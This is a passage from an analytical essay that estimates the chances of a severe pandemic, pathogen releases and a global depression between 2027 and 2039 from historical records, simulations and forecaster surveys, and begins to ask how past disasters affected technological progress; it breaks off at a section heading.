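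Much of this risk overlaps with the risk of a great-power war. The experts' answers imply about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe by 2045 if American and Russian forces fight, and about 9 percent if American and Chinese forces do. Multiplying these by the 15 percent chance of a great-power war gives 1.4 to 2.3 percent, which suggests that most of the risk in the central estimate of 2 percent would come from such a war.

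## Severe pandemics before 2040

Estimates of the chance of a severe pandemic before 2040, meaning one that kills at least 1 percent of the world's people, range from about 2 to 13 percent, depending on the method. The 1918 influenza is the only pandemic in more than a century that probably killed that large a share, so researchers have either looked for more epidemics in older records or run simulations.

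### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compared 476 epidemics of many diseases since 1600 by intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. For the 1918 influenza, they used 32 million deaths. Over three years and in a population of just under 1.9 billion, that is 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

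They then fitted a single heavy-tailed curve to how often epidemics reach a given intensity. It fitted plague, influenza and the other diseases over nearly four orders of magnitude. In the curve's tail, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer. With the published parameters, about one epidemic in 285 is at least as intense as the 1918 influenza.

The number of epidemics per year has varied much more than this curve, so Marani and colleagues let it change over time. If each epidemic has a chance H of reaching some intensity, a year with n epidemics passes without one that does with chance (1 − H)^n. They averaged this over the years in each 20-year window:

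**yearly chance = 1 − average of (1 − H)^n**

With H at 0.35 percent, the chance of an epidemic like that of 1918 is 0.35 percent in a year with one epidemic and 3.4 percent in a year with ten.

Since 1600, the yearly chance of a pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu has ranged from 0.11 to 0.89 percent. It was about 0.55 percent around 1918. Based on the rate of epidemics from 2000 to 2019, it is now 0.114 percent, or once in about 880 years (95 percent interval 730 to 1,081), which means a 1.5 percent chance before 2040. A pandemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur once in 129 years, which means a chance of about 10 percent before 2040.

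Much higher figures from the same research still circulate. Marani and colleagues originally gave a range of 0.27 to 1.9 percent a year and a recurrence time of 400 years, which would mean a 3 percent chance before 2040. The journal issued *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023. The corrected article's summary box still gives a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime, but the corrected calculation in the text gives 17 percent. Both figures actually refer to a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, a rough guess at how intense COVID-19 might have been if nobody had tried to slow it.

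The 1.5 percent estimate is slightly too low, because the 1918 influenza killed about 1.7 percent of humanity on these figures, well over the 1 percent threshold for a severe pandemic. A pandemic that killed exactly 1 percent over three years would have an intensity of 3.3 deaths per thousand people per year. On the fitted curve, pandemics of that intensity are about one and a half times as frequent as those of 1918's intensity, which raises the chance before 2040 to 2 percent.

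### Is the current rate really so low?

Marani and colleagues warn that the risk could triple in the coming decades, because new diseases have been passing from animals to people more often. At triple the rate, a pandemic of 1918 intensity would occur every 292 years on average, and the chance of one before 2040 would be 4.4 percent. With the lower threshold of 1 percent of humanity, the chance would be about 6 percent. If the increase took decades to build up, only part of it would occur before 2040.

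A more immediate reason to doubt the low figure is that it implies so few epidemics. If one epidemic in 285 is as intense as that of 1918, a yearly chance of 0.114 percent implies only about one epidemic every three years from 2000 to 2019, while the dataset has more than one a year from 1600 to 1945. Such a large drop is odd because, according to research that Marani and colleagues cite, new diseases were emerging at an accelerating rate. Public health may have improved enough to stop most outbreaks early. But the rule for separating epidemics may also have lowered the count, since it merges outbreaks of the same disease if one ends in the year the next begins.

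Using the average number of epidemics from 1600 to 1945 instead gives a yearly chance of about 0.4 percent, or 5 percent before 2040. Marani and colleagues also tried a conventional method that assumes a constant rate. It gave one pandemic of 1918 intensity every 235 years, which is also about 5 percent before 2040. They reject that method because the rate has not been constant. The constant-rate method is still a sensible fallback for anyone who doubts that the past two decades were as quiet as the dataset suggests.

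### Missing epidemics and modern medicine

The intensity curve uses only epidemics up to 1945. Marani and colleagues left out later ones because vaccines and drugs had ended many of them. The team also excluded diseases that were still spreading, such as HIV/AIDS, malaria and COVID-19. The curve therefore describes how deadly epidemics were before modern medicine.

Leaving out HIV matters little. Its deaths are spread over so many years that its intensity is less than 0.2 deaths per thousand people per year, which is lower than COVID-19's 0.33 and far too low to affect the estimated chance of another pandemic as severe as the 1918 flu.

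A more serious objection is that medicine has improved since 1918, when doctors had no influenza vaccine, no antivirals and no antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many patients. A virus as dangerous as that one would probably kill a smaller share of people today, but the heavy tail limits how much this helps. If medicine and restrictions on daily life prevented seven-eighths of all deaths, a pandemic would need eight times the natural intensity to kill 1 percent of humanity, and on the curve that is only about 4.4 times rarer. The chance before 2040 would fall from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. Such a large reduction is optimistic, because Marani and colleagues take the factor of eight from modeling of COVID-19 in some countries, and poorer countries might get vaccines late or not at all.

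The old records are also patchy. Of the 395 epidemics up to 1945, only 182 have a known death toll. Another 108 are known to have killed fewer than 10,000 people, and Marani and colleagues relied on historical descriptions suggesting that the remaining 105 were small. They varied the recorded intensities at random by up to 50 percent in either direction, and the curve changed little. That test can't account for epidemics that nobody recorded, and there may well have been some in much of Asia, Africa and the Americas in the seventeenth century.

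### A hundred thousand simulated years

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a method that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. It was a working paper for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, and the World Bank published a later version in 2025 in *Disease Control Priorities, Fourth Edition (Volume 2)*.

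The model simulates an outbreak of influenza or a new coronavirus starting somewhere in the world. It draws values at random for how easily the virus spreads, how often it kills, how soon governments respond and when vaccines arrive, using ranges based on past outbreaks. It then spreads the virus through the world's population along known travel routes until transmission stops. Madhav and colleagues repeated this for 100,000 versions of the next year. The share of those years with at least a given number of deaths is the model's estimate of the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad.

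Two of the simulated pandemics show how sensitive the result is. In one, the virus infects 686 million people and kills 12 million. In the other, the virus kills 83 million because it spreads slightly more easily, control measures work a little less well, and 4.5 percent of infected people die instead of 1.7 percent.

In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Very few years come close to that average, because 1.4 percent of the simulated outbreaks cause 68 percent of the deaths. This table shows the yearly chances that Madhav and colleagues report in the World Bank version, converted to chances over 13 years.

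| Deaths worldwide, at least | Chance per year | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 57% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 43% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 29% |
| 80 million | 0.8% | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 8% |
| 220 million | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The simulations give a 10 percent chance of a severe pandemic, defined as one that kills at least 80 million people. That is about five times the estimate based on four centuries of epidemics, even though the simulations include vaccines and cover fewer diseases.

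Part of the gap comes from how deadly the simulated viruses can be. In the model, a pandemic influenza can kill up to 29 percent of the people it infects, while the 1918 virus killed a few percent. Viruses that deadly exist in birds and occasionally infect people, but none has spread widely among humans. Neither history nor simulation can settle the biological question of whether one could spread widely without becoming milder.

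The simulations' average of 2.5 million deaths a year is far above the average since 1919, which is less than 200,000. The influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 killed about 4 to 7 million people in total, scaled up to the population of 2020. COVID-19 directly killed another 11 to 12 million by the end of 2021, a figure that Madhav and colleagues infer from World Health Organization estimates. The 1918 influenza would have killed between 87 and 433 million people in a population of today's size, depending on which historian is right. Including it raises the average since 1890 to between 0.8 and 3.3 million a year. To match the simulations, the true toll in 1918 would have to be about 75 million, more than twice the figure that Marani and colleagues used. This suggests that the simulations lean toward the pessimistic side, but it doesn't refute them, because an average that depends on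 such rare events can't be measured in 137 years.

Outsiders can't easily find out why, because the model's code is proprietary. Most of the paper's authors worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The published confidence intervals are narrow, but they reflect only random variation in which simulated years were drawn, not uncertainty about the model itself. Madhav and colleagues say this, and add that a massive pandemic could provoke a far stronger response than they assumed, or cause society to collapse.

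### How often should another COVID-19 occur?

Madhav and colleagues estimate a 2 to 3 percent yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, and they use this estimate to argue that COVID-19 was not a once-in-a-century event. At that rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic before 2040 is between 23 and 33 percent.

Their table of simulated death tolls implies a higher chance. The 2 to 3 percent is based on reported deaths, of which COVID-19 had caused about 6.5 million by the end of 2022, while the table also includes unreported direct deaths. COVID-19 caused at least 11 million direct deaths in total, and the table puts the chance of a pandemic that size at about 4 percent a year, or roughly 40 percent before 2040.

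The 2023 working paper by Madhav and colleagues puts the annual chance of a repeat of the 1918 influenza at less than 0.001 percent, but its main results give 0.8 percent for 80 million deaths. The same distinction explains the gap, because the lower figure comes from comparing historians' estimates for 1918, which include deaths that officials never recorded, with simulated deaths that officials would report. The 0.8 percent figure is the better match for a pandemic like that of 1918.

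### Counting pandemics since 1889

A simple count of past pandemics gives a rate without a model. There have been five since 1901, and the one before those was the influenza pandemic of 1889. This count starts in 1890 so that the record doesn't open with a known pandemic. If no new pandemic begins in the rest of 2026, the record will contain five in 137 years.

| Pandemics counted | Number since 1890 | Plain average rate, before 2040 | Jeffreys prior, before 2040 |
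|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 38% | 39% |
| At least as deadly as COVID-19, relative to population | 2 | 17% | 20% |
| At least 1 percent of humanity killed | 1 | 9% | 13% |

The 1889 pandemic is a borderline case for the middle row. Historians usually estimate that it killed around a million people, or 0.07 percent of humanity, which is slightly below COVID-19's share even when counting only reported COVID-19 deaths. Including it, and starting the record in 1889, would raise the chance of another pandemic on that scale to 27 percent.

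It is also hard to tell when a pandemic ends. In England and Wales, influenza deaths fell to 3,753 in 1896 and then climbed to 16,245 in 1900. *What we can learn from the dynamics of the 1889 'Russian flu'* raises the possibility that the 1889 pandemic had returned. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* found that later outbreaks sometimes doubled an influenza pandemic's death toll over the following decade. A virus that killed 0.6 percent of humanity in its first two years could therefore have killed more than 1 percent by the tenth. The simulations stop before these later outbreaks, which is one reason Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound. The first two years probably matter most for AI development, since deaths spread over a decade would disrupt work much less.

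The count is a check on the other two methods. At the simulated rate of 0.8 percent a year, we should expect 1.1 severe pandemics in 137 years, and there was one. For pandemics with at least 10 million deaths, the simulated rate of 4.2 percent a year implies nearly six, but there were only two on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. At that rate, the chance of two or fewer is about 7 percent. The simulations therefore fit the past well for severe pandemics but rather badly for those of COVID-19's size, though an increase in the danger over time could explain the mismatch.

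A count that starts in 1890 may overstate how common severe pandemics are, because it includes the 1918 pandemic but leaves out earlier, quieter centuries. If no other pandemic since 1600 killed 1 percent of humanity, the Jeffreys formula gives a 4 percent chance of another before 2040, instead of 13 percent. The early records are too poor for anyone to be sure that none did. The length of the record accounts for much of the disagreement between the simple count and the estimate of Marani and colleagues.

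### Accidental and deliberate releases

The simulations leave out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Madhav and colleagues explain that modeling them would require information about safety practices in particular laboratories and about what terrorists can do.

No known release of a pathogen has caused a severe pandemic, so there is almost no historical base rate. The Jeffreys formula gives a 7 percent chance before 2040, the same as for nuclear use. It would give that figure for anything that has not happened since 1945, so the figure contains no information about laboratories or terrorists.

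Smaller accidental releases may have happened. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 closely resembled viruses from around 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but the answer has a limited effect on the total risk, because there have been two pandemics of that size since 1890 whether COVID-19 arose naturally or escaped from a laboratory. An estimate based on the simple count therefore already includes accidents at their past rate, but they have to be added to an estimate based on the simulations.

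Klotz and Sylvester (2012), in *The unacceptable risks of a man-made pandemic*, tried to estimate the risk of a dangerous virus escaping from a laboratory. They assumed a 0.3 percent chance per year for each laboratory and counted 42 institutions that worked with such viruses. On these figures, the chance of at least one escape in 13 years is 1 − 0.997^(42 × 13), or 81 percent.

An escape often makes one worker ill and spreads no further. Nobody has measured what share of escapes start a pandemic, and the estimate depends mostly on that share. If it were one in 100, these assumptions would give a 1.6 percent chance of a laboratory pandemic in 13 years. If it were one in ten, the chance would be 15 percent.

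Critics object that accident rates from ordinary laboratories don't apply to the few with the strictest precautions. The virologist Ron Fouchier argued this in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), where he calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His point about precautions is reasonable, but the number isn't believable. He multiplied several small chances as if they were independent, and the chance that such a calculation contains a mistake is far greater than one in 33 billion.

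Surveys at least cover accidents and attacks together. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI systems matched a team of leading virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but a test in 2025 suggested that one system already had. With strong safeguards on AI systems and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell back to 0.4 percent. Over 13 years, a yearly risk of 0.3 percent adds up to 4 percent, 0.4 percent to 5 percent, and 1.5 percent to 18 percent.

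Most epidemics that kill 100,000 people would fall far short of a severe pandemic. In the simulations, a pandemic with 80 million deaths is 8.5 times rarer than an outbreak with 80,000. If the same ratio held for releases, the experts' figures would imply a 0.5 percent chance that a release causes a severe pandemic before 2040, or 2.3 percent at the higher yearly risk. For a pandemic with 10 million deaths, the chances would be 2 percent and 11 percent. The ratio could be badly wrong in either direction, since an attacker might choose an unusually deadly virus or one that spreads poorly.

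The XPT's forecasts suggest an upper limit on the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Its superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that deadly by 2100 at 9 percent from all causes and 4 percent from nuclear weapons. That leaves roughly 5 points for pandemics, AI and everything else together, or less than 1 percent before 2040. The experts gave 20 percent for all causes and 8 percent for nuclear weapons, which leaves about 12 points, or 2 percent before 2040. These limits are approximate because medians don't subtract exactly.

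### Ranges for both scales

| Evidence | Severe pandemic | COVID-19's scale or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, current rate | 2% | 10% |
| Marani and colleagues, tripled rate | 6% | 26% |
| Madhav and colleagues, simulations | 10% | 23–43% |
| Count since 1890, Jeffreys prior | 13% | 20% |
| Releases only, scaled from the 2025 survey | 0.5–2% | 2–11% |

Reasonable low, central and high estimates of the chance of a severe pandemic from 2027 to 2039 are 2, 6 and 13 percent. The low estimate assumes that epidemics continue at their current rate and that releases add almost nothing. The central estimate is the 5 percent calculated from the four-century record without the recent drop in epidemics, plus 1 percentage point for releases. The high estimate matches the simple count and is close to the simulation results once releases are added. A figure nearer the low end is more reasonable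 for someone who expects modern vaccines to prevent most deaths.

For a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, the low, central and high estimates are 10, 25 and 45 percent. The central one lies between the estimate from a simple count of past pandemics and the middle of the 23 to 33 percent range that Madhav and colleagues' yearly figures imply. The high estimate uses the simulated rate for 10 million deaths plus a small allowance for releases of pathogens. It is hard to reconcile with only two such pandemics since 1890 unless the danger has recently increased.

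## Global depression before 2040

Depressions are common in individual countries but rare worldwide. Since 1870, world output per person has dropped by 10 percent or more two or three times at most, and the world wars account for all but one of those drops. Any estimate of the risk for 2027 to 2039 therefore depends heavily on a single case, the Great Depression of the 1930s.

### Depressions in single countries

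The standard figures on depressions come from Barro and Ursúa's *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), which uses yearly output per person for 36 countries and consumer spending per person for 24. It counts a depression when output per person falls by at least 10 percent from peak to trough, even if the fall takes several years. For example, the 29 percent drop in American output per person from 1929 to 1933 counts as one depression. The NBER's summary of the research, also titled *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* (2008), wrongly describes the threshold as a 10 percent fall "in a year".

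Barro and Ursúa found 152 depressions in output, with an average fall of 21 percent and an average length of 3.5 years. The 95 depressions in consumer spending were almost the same, at 22 percent and 3.6 years. To get a yearly chance, they divided the number of depressions by the number of years in which a country was not already in one:

152/(4,653 − 530) = 3.7 percent a year

With a threshold of 15 percent instead of 10, the rate drops to 1.9 percent.

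At 3.7 percent a year, an average country has a 39 percent chance of entering a depression within 13 years. That figure is for a single country and can't be used as the chance of a global depression. Among the 36 countries, slightly more than one depression began per year, usually while most of the others kept growing. For example, Russia's output per person fell by 48 percent between 1989 and 1998, while the world economy grew in most of those years.

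Treating the countries as independent would be just as wrong. The average country spent about 11 percent of its years in depression. If depressions struck countries independently, the chance of finding half of the 36 in one at the same time would be about one in 100 million. Yet 22 of the 39 countries in a slightly larger sample had a depression in the early 1930s. Barro and Ursúa sort that sample's depressions by period:

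| Period | Depressions | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Later 1930s, including the Spanish Civil War | 5 | 17% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| After the Second World War | 30 | 17% |

More than half of the 169 depressions date from the two world wars, the 1920s and the Great Depression. Ten of the 15 in the 1920s reached their low point in 1920 or 1921. A few worldwide shocks therefore caused a large share of the depressions, and a global estimate has to be based on the number of shocks instead of the number of countries they hit.

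### Counting global depressions

The World Bank's *Understanding the depth of the 2020 global recession in 5 charts* lists 14 global recessions since 1870, each a fall in world output per person. Four came before the First World War, in 1876, 1885, 1893 and 1908. Five came between 1914 and 1946, in 1914, 1917–21, 1930–32, 1938 and 1945–46. The five since then were in 1975, 1982, 1991, 2009 and 2020. Most of the falls were small, and the one in 1885 was less than 0.1 percent.

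The World Bank's ranking of global recessions shows that only those of 1914, 1930–32 and 1945–46 could have reached 10 percent. In June 2020, the Bank's *COVID-19 to Plunge Global Economy into Worst Recession since World War II* (2020) forecast a 5.2 percent drop in world output that year. With world population growing by about 1 percent a year, this implied a drop of about 6 percent per person. According to BNN Bloomberg (2020), that would have been the fourth-deepest recession in 150 years, after those three. The other ten must therefore have been shallower than about 6 percent, including 1917–21, for which the Bank added up the falls over several years.

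Of the three deeper recessions, the one in 1930–32 was almost certainly deeper than 10 percent. The United States then produced between a fifth and a quarter of world output, so its collapse alone cut world output by 6 or 7 percent. Output per person also fell by 35 percent in Canada, 28 percent in Germany and 19 percent in France. Growth in the Soviet Union offset only a small part of these losses.

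The recessions of 1914 and 1945–46 came with the world wars. The 15 percent chance of a great-power war already includes wars that large, so counting their economic effects separately would count the same disaster twice. The same applies to the economic effects of pandemics, although the downturns of 1917–21 and 2020 did not reach the threshold. In *Depressions and pandemics*, Farrell (2009) quotes an article in which Barro and Ursúa attribute 13 national depressions to the 1918 influenza. In their 2008 paper, they say only that the slumps of 1920–21 may reflect the epidemic. High interest rates and the end of war spending are other likely causes.

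Barro and Ursúa also give a rate for depressions outside wartime, 2.6 percent a year for each country, but it doesn't solve the problem of double counting because they count a country as at war only when it is in active combat itself. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral in both world wars, so the non-war figure includes the depressions they had during those wars.

Without the two wartime cases, the world count is one global depression in the 157 years from 1870 to 2026, assuming none begins in the rest of this year. The next table shows how much difference excluding them makes.

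| Global depressions counted since 1870 | Number | Plain average rate, before 2040 | Jeffreys prior, before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914, 1930–32 and 1945–46 | 3 | 22% | 24% |
| 1930–32 and 1945–46 | 2 | 15% | 18% |
| 1930–32 only | 1 | 8% | 11% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 4% |

The world war years arguably should be excluded from the record too, since a separate peacetime depression could hardly have begun during them. Excluding 1914–18 and 1939–46 raises the Jeffreys estimate from 11 to 12 percent.

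The last row leaves out the 1930s, for readers who blame the Great Depression on the First World War. Many economic historians think that war debts, reparations and the troubled return to the gold standard made the Depression much worse. It still makes more sense to count the 1930s, because the slump began eleven years after the war ended, and an estimate of the harm from a new war would probably not include a depression that far in the future.

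The early figures for world output are rough. They come partly from data that the economic historian Angus Maddison began to compile, and Barro and Ursúa found that he often filled gaps with guesses. He assumed, for example, that Mexico's output grew smoothly through its revolution and civil war, and that Belgium's moved in step with France's during both world wars. Such guesses could hide part of a wartime fall, but they are unlikely to hide a global peacetime depression.

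### How close 2009 and 2020 came

Neither of the two worst recessions since 1946, those of 2009 and 2020, came close to a global depression. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, or about 4 percent per person, much less than the World Bank had forecast that June. The Bank had described the recession it forecast as more than twice as deep as the 2009 one, so output per person fell by at most about 3 percent in 2009. A global depression would need to be at least two and a half times as deep as the 2020 recession and more than three times as deep as the 2009 one.

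Few individual countries reached the threshold in 2009 either. In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, Barro and Ursua (2011) extended their data to 40 countries and to the end of 2009, and found no fall in output of 10 percent or more. Iceland and Japan came closest, at 9 percent. Consumer spending in Iceland fell by 25 percent, but Iceland was not in their 28-country sample for spending. The data also miss the following years, when output in Greece fell by about a quarter.

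Ordinary global recessions are much more frequent than depressions. Kose, Sugawara and Terrones, in *Global Recessions*, identify four in the seven decades before the pandemic, in 1975, 1982, 1991 and 2009. Adding 2020 makes five in the 80 years since 1946, a rate that implies a 56 percent chance of another before 2040. Because recessions are this common, a forecast that the world economy will shrink at some point in the 2030s is not a reason to raise the estimate for a depression.

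### Has economic policy lowered the risk?

Governments can now do things to prevent a depression that they couldn't or wouldn't do in 1930. They insure bank deposits, central banks lend to banks in a panic, and few countries tie their money to gold. Taxes fall and benefit payments rise automatically in a slump, which supports spending. If these changes make depressions less likely, a rate of depressions estimated from a period that includes the 1930s is too high for today.

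Barro and Ursúa's data offer some support for this. The 21 countries they class as OECD members, a group of mostly rich democracies, had 19 depressions in the 44 years before the First World War, a rate of about 2 percent per country per year. From the end of the Second World War to 2006 they had six. Two of those, in the United States and Britain, resulted from demobilization, when output fell because factories stopped making weapons but consumer spending held steady. The other four, in Finland, Iceland and New Zealand, amount to a rate of about 0.3 percent per country per year.

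Better statistics may explain part of that improvement. Barro and Ursúa think better measurement is the main reason growth in these countries looks steadier after 1948 than before 1914, and some of the early depressions may also be artifacts of poor data. The improvement was also smaller in the 18 other countries in the sample, which had 24 depressions after the war, a rate of about 2 percent per country per year. Countries outside the old OECD group now produce a much larger share of world output than they did in 1950.

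The long gap since the last global depression is weak evidence that policy prevents them. There was no global depression from 1870 to 1913 either, when governments had almost none of these tools. If we count only the 1930s as a global depression, the rate from 1870 to 1946 was one in 77 years, or 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without one is 35 percent.

The 2008 financial crisis can support arguments both for and against a depression before 2040. *The Great Depression and the Great Recession* (Bianchi, 2015) used a statistical model to identify the pattern of stock returns typical of the Great Depression. The probability that markets were in that state stayed close to zero for decades, then jumped briefly during the crisis. Central banks may have prevented a second Great Depression, or the resemblance may have been superficial. If policy did prevent one, governments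 would have to respond equally well next time, and most rich countries now have far more public debt than in 2007.

We can combine the two views with the mixture method used for great-power war. Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that the old rate of 1.3 percent still holds and a 50 percent chance that policy has cut it by four-fifths, to 0.26 percent.

| Step | Old rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
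| Prior weight | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of 80 years without a global depression | 35% | 81% |
| New weight | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of one in 13 years | 15.5% | 3.3% |

The combined chance before 2040 is 0.30 × 15.5 + 0.70 × 3.3, or 7 percent. Someone more skeptical about policy, with a prior of 65 percent on the old rate, would get 9 percent. The assumed four-fifths cut in the old rate is a guess, but assuming a cut of one-half would raise the combined estimate only to 11 percent.

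### After a stock-market crash

Another way to estimate the risk starts from a stock-market crash, which is how many people expect the present boom in AI investment to end. In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, Barro and Ursúa (2009) defined a crash as a loss of at least 25 percent after inflation, over one or more years. They defined a minor depression as a fall of at least 10 percent in output or consumer spending, and a major one as a fall of at least 25 percent, so the minor figures include the major cases. They found 232 crashes and 100 depressions in 30 countries up to 2006. In 71 cases a crash and a depression overlapped or came in adjacent years, usually with the crash slightly earlier.

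| Circumstances of the crash | Chance of a minor depression | Chance of a major depression |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 31% | 10% |
| Country at war | 73% | 45% |
| Country not at war | 22% | 3% |
| Not at war, with a banking or currency crisis | 31% | 4% |
| Not at war, with a banking or currency crisis and most other countries in trouble | 46% | 8% |

The first version of the paper covered 25 countries, and its abstract gave slightly different numbers, which The American Prospect quotes. They were 30 and 11 percent for all crashes, and 20 and 3 percent outside wartime.

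The absence of a crash is even more informative. In a year without one, the chance of entering a minor depression drops from 3.8 to 1 percent, and the chance of entering a major one from 0.9 to 0.07 percent.

The crisis of 2008 soon tested these odds. American stocks lost 37 percent after inflation that year, and Barro put the chance of a depression in the United States at 20 percent. No depression followed, but one such outcome is hardly evidence against a 20 percent forecast. The larger sample provides stronger evidence, because no country in it had a 10 percent fall in output by the end of 2009, even though many belonged in the table's last row, where the historical chance was 46 percent. Still, these countries all faced the same crisis and many of the same policies, so their results are closer to one observation than to a dozen independent ones.

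### What a collapse of the AI boom would do

A crash of some kind before 2040 is more likely than not. The United States had eight crashes by this definition from 1869 to 2008, which implies a 52 percent chance of at least one in 13 years. The rate for all 30 countries is 10 percent a year, which implies a 75 percent chance.

The two worst American stock-market crashes between the Second World War and 2008 did not cause a depression. Stocks lost 49 percent in 1973–74 and 42 percent in 2000–02, when the internet boom ended. The internet crash is the obvious comparison for AI, and the World Bank lists no global recession in those years. Stocks lost less in 2008, but a global recession followed because banks had lent heavily against houses and were close to failing.

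The danger from an AI crash therefore depends more on who loses the money than on how far share prices fall. If technology companies have paid for data centers mostly from profits and share sales, shareholders bear the losses, as they mostly did in 2000–02. If banks, insurers and other lenders have financed much of the spending, unpaid loans could set off a banking crisis. In such a crisis, a country's chance of at least a minor depression rises from 22 to 31 percent, or to 46 percent if most other countries are in trouble too.

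Even a depression in the United States would usually fall far short of a global one. The country produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so a 10 percent fall there would directly lower the world total by about 2.5 percent. A global depression would also require large falls in Europe, China and elsewhere at the same time, as in the 1930s, when output fell by 20 to 35 percent in several large economies. The odds of a major national depression are therefore a better guide to the risk of a global one than the odds of a minor national depression. The odds of a major one range from 3 percent outside wartime to 8 percent in a worldwide banking crisis.

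If the chance of a crash before 2040 is 60 percent, this method gives a 2 to 5 percent chance of a global depression. Someone who is certain that the AI boom will end in a crash would get 3 to 8 percent. These figures are very rough. The 3 percent comes from about five major depressions after 192 crashes, and the Great Depression accounts for several of the five. The Great Depression is also the only event in the world count, so the two methods are not independent and it would be wrong to add their results.

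An AI crash could also delay AI development without causing a depression, since investors might stop paying for new data centers while the rest of the economy barely slowed. The estimates here exclude this, so a forecaster who expects an AI crash has to allow for it separately.

### The range

A reasonable central estimate of the chance of a global depression from 2027 to 2039 is 8 percent, excluding any caused by a war or pandemic. A reasonable low estimate is 3 percent, which assumes that policy since 1945 has cut the risk by four-fifths. A reasonable high estimate is 15 percent, which assumes that the rate from 1870 to 1946 still holds.

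The central estimate of 8 percent is based on the rate of one global depression in 157 years, and it lies between the mixture's two results of 7 and 9 percent. It is lower than the Jeffreys estimate of 11 percent because that formula does not account for deposit insurance, central-bank lending or other changes since the 1930s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' guess of about 10 percent over 20 years is similar, since it is equivalent to 7 percent over 13 years. Someone who expects an AI crash to bring down large banks could reasonably choose a figure above 8 percent, but would need to explain why central banks, which contained the 2008 crisis, would fail to contain this one.

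## What past wars, pandemics and depressions did to technological progress

No major war, pandemic or depression since 1800 seems to have halted global technological progress for five years or more. But the world wars slowed progress in some areas, and several wars set individual countries back badly. This record gives a starting value for the second factor in the calculation, the effect of an event once it has occurred. The value is rough because there are few comparable events, and some of them helped cause others.

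### Ten events, chosen before scoring

Examples can support almost any view of how disasters affect technology. Radar and penicillin suggest that wars speed up progress, and the fall of Rome suggests that a collapse can undo it for centuries. To avoid picking cases for their outcomes, we have to decide which disasters to include before looking at what each did to technology.

The past events that match the dangers covered so far are four wars (the Napoleonic Wars, both world wars and the Korean War), five pandemics (1889, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2020) and the global depression of the 1930s. This list starts around 1800 because technology changed too slowly before then for anyone to notice a five-year gap. It leaves out the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 and four shorter wars between European powers from 1853 to 1871, and it counts the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as part of the Second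 World War.

Each event gets a score for its effect on the world frontier, the best technology available anywhere. An event can halt the frontier, slow it, redirect it toward other uses or speed it up, and a long war may do several of these in different fields. Halts within a single country get a separate score. Few short events could stop progress for five years, so a list without halts may still include many delays.

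### What the usual measures miss

Patent counts cover many fields and go back a long way, but they give a trivial gadget the same weight as the transistor and leave out whatever companies and armies keep secret. Counts of granted patents can also mislead about when invention rose or fell. Applications to the US patent office fell 37 percent, from 89,752 in 1929 to 56,558 in 1933. Yet the number of patents it granted rose from 45,267 in 1929 to 53,458 in 1932, presumably because examiners were still working through earlier applications.

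Economists often use *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to a combined measure of labor and capital, to measure technological progress. When it rises, the same workers and machines are producing more, usually because of better technology or organization. But it rises when factories adopt an old invention as well as when someone makes a new one. It tends to fall in a slump because factories run below capacity, even though people still know how to run them.

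Scientific papers record basic research, and their citations show who was learning from whom. But papers leave out most industrial work and all secret work. For example, American physicists largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, just before research on it expanded enormously.

The cost of computing comes closest to measuring the frontier directly, and it is the measure most relevant to AI. Nordhaus estimates in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) that computing became perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year, or about tenfold every five years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* compares several long series and finds a similar pace in most of them, though estimates using another measure of performance put the time for a tenfold gain at 4 to 7.7 years.

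Even this series can't always show whether progress stopped. Before 1940, efficiency grew at a rate of ten times a century, or 2.3 percent a year, so a five-year halt would have left computing only about 11 percent less efficient than expected, far too small a difference to detect in such rough estimates. A halt after 1940 should be much easier to find, because efficiency normally rose ninefold in five years. But the long-run average can't rule one out. If progress had stopped for five of the 61 years, growth of 61 percent a year in the other 56 would have produced the same total. To rule out a halt, we also need the dates of particular machines.

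### How the First World War split science

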